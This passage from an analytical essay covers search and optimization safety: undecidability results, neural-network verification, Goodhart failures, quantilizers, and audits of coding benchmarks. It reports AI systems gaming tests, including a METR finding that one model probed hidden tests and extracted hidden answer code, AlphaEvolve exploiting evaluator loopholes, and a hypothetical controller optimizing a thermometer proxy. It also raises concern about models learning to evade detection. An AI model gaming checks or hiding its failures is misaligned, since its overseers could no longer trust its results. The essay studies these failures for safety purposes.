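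So an idealized recurrent network can implement any program, but no network that anyone has run on a computer can.

### A false theorem and an undecidable question

If the safety condition is that a program must never output 0, a domain of all programs includes an unsafe one that outputs 0 and stops, so the statement "this domain contains nothing unsafe" is false and cannot be proved. The statement can also be false of a domain without Turing machines. A recurrent network whose weights and constants are all zero outputs 0 at every step, on any hardware. The statement is also false of the five heating plans, because they include the fire.

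The result depends on the safety condition. The domain proof for lines of best fit relied on the fact that a pair of numbers can't open a file or send a message. A network's weights are also numbers, and running the network is arithmetic. If the software only does that arithmetic and shows somebody the result, no recurrent network will open a file either, whatever program it imitates. But running the idealized network, unlike evaluating a line, isn't guaranteed to finish.

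Sorting the individual members of a universal domain into safe and unsafe is a different problem, and it is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every member. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. A property is *extensional* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and some don't.

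The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. (If someone had a halting tester, they could write a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicted.) Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs 0. Take any program A and any input w, and write a new program B as follows:

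1. Run A on w and ignore whatever it produces.
2. Output 0.

If A halts on w, B reaches its second line and outputs 0. If A runs forever, B never outputs anything. A checker that could determine whether B ever outputs 0 could therefore determine whether A halts on w, which is impossible in general.

The same argument works for any other nontrivial extensional property if the second line of B is changed. If A runs forever, B never answers. A program that never answers either has the property or lacks it, and because the property is nontrivial, some other program differs from it in this respect. If B's second line runs that other program, deciding whether B has the property again decides whether A halts. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 instructions, which a checker can verify by counting.

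Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for what they call RNN machines. Their examples of extensional properties include robustness, which they define as continuity, meaning that small enough changes to the input make only small changes to the output. They show that RNN machines and Turing machines can compute the same functions and that an algorithm can translate each into the other, so Rice's theorem carries over.

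However, besides the neural operations of adding vectors, multiplying them by matrices and applying a nonlinear function, an RNN machine has four ordinary computer instructions: halt, clear a register, add 1, and subtract 1 or jump. Those four are enough to compute anything computable, so the theorem would still be true without the neural operations. Extending the result to plain recurrent networks requires Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, which again assumes unlimited precision and time.

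Dantsin and Wolpert also remark that their result does not prevent anyone from testing such properties for restricted classes of networks, just as similar results about programs have not prevented people from verifying software. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about *every* program. It still allows the one-line proof that a particular loop prints only 1s, and a sound checker that filters the output of a search over all programs, keeping every unsafe program out of the domain.

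### Finite networks

Real computers have finite memory, so the undecidability disappears in principle. A network with D neurons of 64 bits each has at most 2^(64D) hidden states. If it receives no further input, it must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself. To learn whether it ever outputs 0, run it until the first repeat. (If it does receive inputs, the search has to try each possible input from each state it reaches, but it still ends.)

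Checking every state can take a very long time. One neuron has about 1.8 × 10^19 states, which would take a computer about 585 years to check at a billion per second. Two neurons could take 10^22 years. Merrill cites a similar result about whether a recurrent network computes the same function as a given weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that outputs numbers. This question is undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable over a finite set of strings, although the worst cases take exponential time.

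A network that reads one input of fixed size and then stops is simpler, because nobody needs to track its states. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits, so it has about 10^1888 possible values. That is too many to try, so any practical proof has to cover many inputs at once.

### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should stop trying to certify arbitrary systems. They propose building systems only from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned. They call a system aligned if a judge, a program that reads an input and the corresponding output, approves the output for every input. They also require every system to halt after finitely many steps, because a judge can't evaluate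 an output that the system never produces.

Guaranteeing that a system halts does not by itself make its other properties decidable, contrary to the claim as Melo and colleagues state it. Let program C take a whole number n, run some other program A for n steps, and output 0 if A has finished by then and 1 if it hasn't. C halts on every input, but it outputs 0 for some n exactly when A halts. If 0 is the unsafe output, a method that could decide whether C is safe for any A would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' own decidable case is a network with a fixed input length of L bits. The result depends on that fixed length, which lets a computer try all 2^L inputs one by one.

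Building from parts proved safe works when combining them preserves the safety condition. Their example is running time: if two layers each take a fixed amount of computation, a stack of the two does as well. Likewise, if two BPF programs contain only forward jumps, so does the program that runs one after the other. But two programs that each append at most 500 bytes to an 800-byte buffer are harmless alone and can overflow it together. Somebody therefore has to find operations that preserve the particular condition they care about, which may be most of the work.

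Their other proposal is a filter that works with any model that halts. The filter runs the model and shows its output to the judge. If the judge approves, the filter returns that output. Otherwise it returns a stock output that the judge is known to approve. In the heating example, whenever the model picks the fire, the filter opens the blinds instead. The domain "any network, stopped after a thousand steps, followed by the filter" has a domain proof relative to that judge, and nobody needs to understand the network. The filter adds running time, and some of its answers are useless.

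The judge still has to be correct, and writing a correct one may be harder than building the model. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model that halts after every reply loses its guarantee when a developer runs it in a loop as an agent. The loop may never end, and the judge evaluates only one reply at a time. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. This restores halting, but individually acceptable replies could still add up to something dangerous, so the judge would have to evaluate the complete run.

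### Systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues' workaround fails for systems that rewrite themselves. He grants that one fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, though possibly intractable. But a self-modifying system may later become a different finite system, so he thinks the guarantee must hold across all finite configurations. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

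The standard in this reply is stricter than safety requires. A system needs a guarantee only for the configurations it can reach. No algorithm can list *all* the statements that hold at every finite size, but people often prove individual ones. For example, the correctness proof for argmax covers lists of every finite length.

His main theorem concerns a rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the program that never answers is unsafe. Suppose the rule depends only on what the program computes, turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and does not turn the program that never answers into a safe one. Then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether applying the rule once will leave its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status under the rule is an extensional property that some programs have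 and others don't.

The theorem looks sound, but the corollary he draws from it, the "Safety-Generality Dichotomy", is problematic. It states that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program already known to be safe will also be safe, and that lasting certification is possible only once the system stops changing what it computes. He infers that only narrow AI can be given a lasting safety certificate.

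His own example contradicts the claim about the next version. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the answer to input 0. The rule therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always replies "safety will be lost" is always right. The problem in the theorem is undecidable because an algorithm would have to classify all programs, including ones nobody knows to be safe. The corollary leaves those programs out, and this restriction is unstated.

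Lasting certification doesn't require the system to stop changing, either. In one example, a program is safe if it answers every input and never answers 0, and the rule changes every answer of 1 to 0 and adds 1 to every other answer. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions, since it makes the program that always answers 1 unsafe. If the system starts with the program that always answers 2, the next program always answers 3, the one after that always answers 4, and so on forever. The system computes something new at every step, but it stays safe because its answers start at 2 and only increase.

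No single algorithm can certify every self-modifying system in advance, but developers can still choose a system whose changes they can analyse. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply if the system may use only a small, fixed set of transformations, though this restriction removes some of its capacity to improve. Melo and colleagues recommend a similar approach. Developers could also let a new version run only after a sound checker has accepted a proof that it is safe. If the first version is safe and no version can alter or bypass the checker, every later version is safe too, by induction. The system may get stuck when it can't find a proof for a good change, but it doesn't have to stop changing altogether.

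Gumbau Mezquita also argues that if a verifier examines a system's behavior on only finitely many inputs, some system behaves perfectly on all of them and badly everywhere else. This is true of testing, but he extends it to any verifier that finishes in finite time, reasoning that nobody can finish inspecting infinitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the program doesn't have to inspect them one by one.

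### What people can prove about one network

Neural-network verifiers do this for whole regions of inputs. For example, a small network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that is their sum. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is very common in neural networks. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because it treats the two neurons as independent, when one is large only if the other is small. The kernel's checker rejected a safe write to an 800-byte buffer for the same reason. Splitting the problem into two cases, which together cover every value of x, gives a tighter bound. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron is 0 and the output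 is also at most 1.

This method, *branch and bound*, computes rough bounds and splits only where they are too loose. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n cases, since each neuron either passes its input through or outputs 0, and within each case the network is a linear function. A verifier that can keep splitting until every neuron's case is fixed will therefore eventually settle any such question. The time this takes depends on how many cases the rough bounds can settle without splitting.

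The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and output steering advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove, for example, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, so the worst case is 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive neurons. The problem has since become routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as a worked example for software users.

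ACAS Xu also remains a benchmark in the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 2026.

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical problem has a classifier of handwritten digits, one image and a small number ε. The tool must either prove that changing each pixel by up to ε never changes the predicted digit, or produce an altered image for which it does. The problems in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total, so a benchmark of 100 problems with equal time limits allows 3.6 minutes for each.

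A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, so a single error cancels 15 successes. Running out of time costs nothing. The organizers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, the violation counts only if the tool can produce an input that demonstrates it. This catches a false proof when some other tool finds the counterexample, but a false proof that nobody refutes earns full marks. (Rounding errors are one way for a proof to go wrong.)

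α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first among the seven tools in the final ranking. It computes its bounds on graphics processors and can handle recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The benchmarks ranged from the small ACAS Xu networks to image classifiers as large as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. Not every tool attempted the large benchmarks, and those that did had not necessarily solved them. A team from Vanderbilt University added a statistical method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

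The properties are much narrower than the word "safe" suggests. Proving that a label is stable around one image doesn't show that the label is correct, and the proof doesn't cover images outside that neighbourhood. Competition problems also treat the network on its own. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on a separate competition that studies networks together with the systems they control, such as a vehicle whose next position depends on the network's last command. Proving that two aircraft stay apart would require this second kind of result, because good advice at each moment doesn't by itself determine where the aircraft end up.

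Still, these tools are enough to certify a search over networks against properties people can write down, if the search returns only networks that pass. K2 does this with kernel programs.

### Learned optimization

Most trained networks never go through such a check, because nobody can write down the property that matters or the verifier would take too long. Developers may still fully understand the training procedure, which is gradient descent on a known metric over networks of a known shape. Hubinger and colleagues, whose search-based definition of an optimizer was introduced earlier, warned in 2019 that the network this procedure returns may itself be an optimizer, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer has its own process, metric and domain, which nobody chose.

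Suppose developers train a heating controller on a thousand winter evenings and score it by how close the room comes to 21 °C. The winning network contains a small search over heating plans, and it ranks the plans by the predicted thermometer reading rather than the room's temperature. In all the training houses the thermometer hung far from any heat source, so its reading matched the room and the controller got excellent scores. Somebody then installs the controller in a kitchen with the thermometer beside the gas oven. Lighting the oven with the door open now brings the reading closest to 21 °C, so the controller does it. The training process worked as intended, and its metric measured the right thing on every training evening.

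Melo and colleagues consider this kind of switch unlikely in small models but theoretically possible in large enough ones. It is difficult to detect from outside. Whether a network searches internally depends on its algorithm and isn't an extensional property, since a long lookup table could give exactly the same answers without searching. Unless observers can turn the network into readable code, they must infer what it optimizes for from cases where the possible objectives would lead to different behavior, and they may not think of the cases involving the thermometer.

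The inner search is subject to the same conditions as any other, though. A controller restricted to the three safe plans can't light the oven, whatever its objective. *safety data sheets for optimization processes* similarly recommends confining programs nobody understands to as small a part of the whole system as possible. For example, a network might build a 3D model of a room from camera footage and pass it to a well-understood program that chooses where to move. People can compare the model with the actual room, which they can't do with a network trained to turn footage directly into movements, but the system could still send a robot down a staircase if the network leaves it out of the model.

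## Relying on the metric when unsafe candidates remain

If a robot's map lacks the staircase, the route over the edge is still in its domain, and only that route's score can keep the planner from choosing it. Safety then depends on the margin condition, which is that the best safe candidate outscores every unsafe one by more than the process's error. StrivingForLegibility calls for people to "sufficiently understand" the metric, which might mean no more than knowing its formula. But checking the margin condition requires knowing how high the unsafe candidates can score, and people can know a short formula without knowing that.

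Suppose the heating controller scores a plan by reading the thermometer after half an hour and subtracting 5 points from 100 for every degree the reading differs from 21 °C. Anyone can score a single plan this way. But if the domain holds a million combinations of the things in the house, someone who knows the formula still doesn't know which combination scores highest.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

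Suppose 999,900 of the million plans warm the thermometer and the room equally. Their scores are exactly right and are spread evenly from 0 to 95. The other 100 plans hold a small flame under the thermometer. The thermometer reads 21 °C, so these plans score 100, but the room stays at 5 °C, so they should score 20. They are also the unsafe plans, because the flame may set fire to the wall.

By the usual standards this metric is excellent. It overrates the average plan by 0.008 points, and its correlation with the true scores is above 0.999. Someone who checks 1,000 plans at random has a 90% chance of finding no fault at all. The trouble appears only as the search becomes more selective:

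| Top-scoring plans kept | Share that use the flame | Average score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 94.6 | 93.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 95.5 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 20 |

Selecting plans by score helps at first. As selection narrows past the top 10,000, the average score keeps rising but the room gets colder, and argmax returns a flame plan every time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimizing is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. The 100 flame plans are a crude version of a long tail.

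In this example, an easy remedy is to look at the top hundred plans before using any of them, since the first one would reveal the fault. But this works only if the search used for the check is at least as good as the search people use later. A weak search that never finds a plan scoring above 95 points would turn up nothing wrong, and a better search would find the plans involving flames after people had stopped checking.

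### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of divergence that selection can cause between a metric and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose a scout's rating is a player's ability plus random noise, where ability and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average rating and average ability are both 50. A player rated 90 has an expected ability of 70, because on average half of the extra 40 points is noise. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest kind of failure to overcome, since the scout can use Bayes' rule to mark the 90 down to 70. This corrects the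 forecast but doesn't change which player the scout picks, because every rating moves halfway back towards 50 and the ranking stays the same.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is just the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, and prefers to reserve Goodhart's name for unexpected failures. The objection seems fair for safety. Picking the tallest players gives a worse team than the ratings predict, but still a better one than picking at random. Such noise is dangerous mainly when it happens to favour unsafe candidates.

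In extremal failure, optimization selects candidates outside the range where anyone checked the metric. Suppose the true value of running a heater at power x is x − x²/100, and engineers who have only tried powers from 0 to 10 use the metric x. In that range, the metric is off by at most 1. An optimizer free to choose any power up to 200 picks 200, where the metric gives 200 and the true value is −200. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, a fault that more data from ordinary days won't reveal.

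Causal failure comes from acting on the world. A company that puts windmills wherever a wind map shows strong winds may slow the wind enough to make a previously correct map wrong. A teacher who alters exam marks changes the measure without anyone learning more, just as the flame under the thermometer changes the reading without changing the temperature it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a learned score may come to reward length, and selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

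Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. The cobra breeders are the usual example, though Manheim and Garrabrant call the story only "supposedly" historical. They also model an agent who acts before the selection. For example, a gas supplier might draw up the list of heating plans, keeping only the gas plans that the metric overrates and the electric plans that it underrates. Every score follows the formula, yet whoever picks the top scorer will nearly always pick gas.

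Argmax has no goals, so it can't act like the supplier, but a language model that writes its own answers might. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its results are unlikely to capture adversarial failure, because the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and that the results might break down with stronger models.

### Audits of two coding benchmarks

Tests for computer programs ought to be among the best-understood metrics, because they are short pieces of code that an engineer can read, and each submission either passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, submits a change, and succeeds if the change passes all the hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

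OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that were not part of the task. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix with any other name failed.
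- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The auditors chose problems that a model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the set, but it still amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. If those were strictly impossible to solve from the description alone, an honest solver could not score above about 84%, and the best scores had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes naming a parameter that the task required but did not mention. The last few points on the benchmark therefore increasingly measured what models remembered from training.

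OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

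Most of these faults make the tests reject good work, which a sound checker may also do. Low coverage is the fault that matters for safety, because it can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), while the pipeline flagged it as the main problem in 4.1% (about 30). The engineers had the description, the tests and a reference solution, yet their estimate of how often the metric accepts something it shouldn't was more than twice the pipeline's. OpenAI adds that such flaws are easier to find than they used to be, because models can now help inspect the tests.

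### Cheating on measured tasks

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon" for each model. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a full day of work.

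In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some attempts the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

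METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If METR discards the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

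All three estimates come from the same set of attempts. The formula for a time horizon is public and nobody disputes it, but its value depends on which attempts deserve to count, and somebody has to read the attempts to decide. Undetected cheating would also count as success under METR's standard method. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggests that monitoring would catch worse. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusion as a result.)

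### Checkers as metrics

Some searches use an automatic checker as their only metric. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses this search as an argmax over programs and says that a passing result is strong evidence if the evaluator is reliable.

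Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. But it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, for example when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points.

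For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at all of those points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between each pair. Random functions rarely do this, so trials on them may not reveal the problem. But if negative values improve a candidate's score, optimizing that score favors functions that go negative between the test points. An evaluator that computes bounds over whole intervals, as neural-network verifiers do, would reject the function.

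The repair is worth making because an exact checker allows many ways of generating solutions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that once the checker is correct, the code that proposes solutions can be anything from a fixed pattern to a randomized search. The mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

A sound checker does not remove that job. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős Problem 124, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked within the hour for someone to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. In Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao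 explains that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when he stated the problem, which made it a consequence of a known result. Aristotle had not cheated and Lean had correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem was easier than the problem people cared about.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, guards against both faults in its set of 68 open conjectures. A separate proof checker examines every submission against a trusted formal statement. Where no formal statement existed, Epoch generated one automatically and a mathematician checked whether it matched the original problem.

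### Yudkowsky's view and the replies

Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion about metrics, according to others in the debate. They report his view as being that nobody should even try to build AI by giving a metric to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer and setting it loose on the world, because a metric that could be used this way is too hard to write. A metric that gives every unsafe candidate a score of minus infinity certainly exists as a mathematical function, but the difficulty is in writing it down.

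The main argument for the view is that human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow limits, such as temperature and the oxygen in the air. Any metric people write will omit most of them. To push what the metric does include to an extreme value, an optimizer will probably have to push something else far from normal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with a formal version of this argument, in which leaving some human preferences out of the goal can be catastrophic once the system uses its resources optimally.

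One reply is that the domain matters more than the metric, as in fitting a line to data. Yudkowsky could agree, since his claim is about optimizers that act on the world, but the reply does mean that his argument doesn't apply to a search whose domain has been proven safe.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has replied that only an incompetent designer would fail to include a way to add terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. People do repair metrics this way. In 2024, OpenAI's experts removed bad problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI dropped the repaired version in 2026, and then dropped its recommended successor. Each failure did little harm beyond producing misleading scores, and there was time to try again. The method is much less attractive if the first failure is irreversible, or if the optimizer has learned to hide its failures.

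Others would keep the imperfect metric but limit how hard anything optimizes it. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a way to get outputs that are merely good enough from an untrusted optimizer. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, the best-known proposal of this type, comes with a proof.

### The bound for quantilizers

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition. Let D(a) be the probability of candidate a under the trusted distribution. Each candidate in the top-scoring fraction q that the quantilizer keeps gets the probability D(a)/q, where dividing by q makes the total equal 1. If only part of the last candidate fits, it gets proportionally less. Everything below it gets zero. So for every candidate, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

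Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the expected harm from candidate a, which is zero or more. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all candidates:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. This bound does not depend on the metric, so it would hold even if an adversary had written the metric.

Suppose D chooses each of the million heating plans with equal probability, and a flame plan causes €100,000 of damage on average. D has a 0.0001 chance of choosing a flame plan, so one run has an expected harm of 0.0001 × €100,000 = €10. The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is then €100 for q = 0.1 and €1,000 for q = 0.01. Its expected harm equals the bound in both cases, because the unsafe plans have the highest scores and all of them fall in the kept fraction. The average true score is 47.5 for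 D, 90.2 for q = 0.1 and 93.8 for q = 0.01. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth therefore adds 3.6 points of warmth and €900 of expected damage an evening.

No household would accept even €100 an evening, so D would have to be much safer than this. To be 95% confident that D picks an unsafe plan less than once in a million runs, we would have to observe about three million runs without one. If the worst harm is enormous, a long record of ordinary choices may be of very little use for estimating the expected harm.

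The proof also requires that harm never be negative, so that hidden benefits cannot offset it. Suppose the metric omits a loss of 1,000 on every candidate in the top tenth and a gain of about 111 on all the others. The omissions average out to zero under D, so D looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 1,000 every time. Carey's version of the theorem allows hidden gains up to some limit b, but lowers the guaranteed performance by b(1 − q)/q. If the gains have no limit, only plain imitation of D keeps a guarantee.

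MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires 25 unusual steps in a row, and a trusted operator takes each step 10% of the time. The operator would complete the sequence about once in 10^25 attempts. If those steps score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes every one and causes the disaster on its first attempt, even though no single step became more than ten times as likely. Quantilizing over complete plans instead of single steps restores the bound, but requires a trusted distribution over them.

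Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor metrics. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. Ordinary optimizers got high scores in all three tasks but did badly at the real aim. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better at the real aim in every task. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations to learn from, so they could only approximate the distribution in the theorem.

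An exchange on Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. When sampling from D takes little compute, a simple substitute is to draw n candidates and return the best. A candidate a can be returned only if it is among the n draws, which by the union bound has probability at most n × D(a). Taking the best of 100 draws therefore meets the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

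Developers who train language models on human feedback often use a looser restriction, as *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions. They penalize the model's KL divergence from an earlier version. KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier an output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs. The penalty limits this average, so a single output can still become much more likely. For example, raising the probability of one harmful output from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could not raise that probability above one in 100,000.

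In a rich domain, one of the candidates may be to hand the whole job to an unrestricted maximizer. A system that accepts anything good enough won't rule this out, since a maximizer's results will usually be good enough. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if it is very unlikely under the trusted distribution D, but people delegate work to optimizers all the time. If the heating engineers routinely install scheduling software and let it choose the plan, delegation is an ordinary choice under D and the bound does little to prevent it.

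## Whether the search stays inside its stated domain

Quantilizers, margins and domain proofs concern the candidate that a search returns and don't restrict what the computer does while it searches. Safety depends only on the returned candidate if three further premises hold: the code returns only members of the domain, scoring a candidate does no harm, and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

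The premise about scoring is the easiest to overlook. The heating controller looked up its scores in a table, so nothing in the house changed until the program returned a plan. Suppose it instead scores each plan by running it for half an hour and reading the thermometer. Argmax over all five plans still returns the heat pump at full power, and the best safe plan still beats the best unsafe one by 10 points. But the controller has to light a fire on the living-room floor to get the fire's score of 80. Restricting the domain to the three safe plans prevents this, as long as the process never scores anything outside the domain. K2 does score unsafe kernel programs, but it doesn't load them into a kernel to do so.

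*Selection vs Control* describes selection, or optimization that picks from explicit possibilities, as a process in which "only the final output matters". It contrasts this with control, as in a heat-seeking missile that steers by feedback from its sensors. A controller that tries out plans in a real house does some of both.

The premise about the code is usually the easiest to establish. For argmax over a nonempty list, the proof takes one line because `best` is only ever assigned values from the list. But a proof about the returned value covers only the *stated domain*, the set of candidates people believe the search is choosing from. The *actual reach* of a search is everything the running system can change.

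### Logical games and real ones

The earlier proof that a tic-tac-toe program never loses applies to what Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, calls a logical game, where the board and two players are the whole universe and the rules are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the board while the opponent looks away. Yudkowsky therefore counts real-world chess as a rich domain and logical chess as a narrow one. He adds that everything in the real universe interacts (a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon), so for an indisputably narrow domain he has to imagine a logical game of tic-tac-toe.

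These examples involve a player who breaks the rules, but an ordinary move can also have effects outside the logical game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. In one story, from a 1997 student tournament in Texas, programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. A stone that far out is nearly worthless in the logical game, but the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A square grid stored at one byte per square needs about a terabyte to include a stone a million squares away in both directions.

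The students thought of the domain as moves on an infinite board, where no square is out of bounds. A proof that the network only returned squares would have been correct but would not have protected the other machines.

In another of these stories, a search looked for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The experimenters then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected that the arm could now only push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found motions that hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and they held it firmly. The experimenters had wrongly assumed that the arm could not grasp without a command to grasp. An allow list of heating plans can rest on a similar assumption. "Heat pump at full power" is a command, and someone has to show what it can do in the particular house before the entry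 counts as safe.

### Circuits that used unmodelled physics

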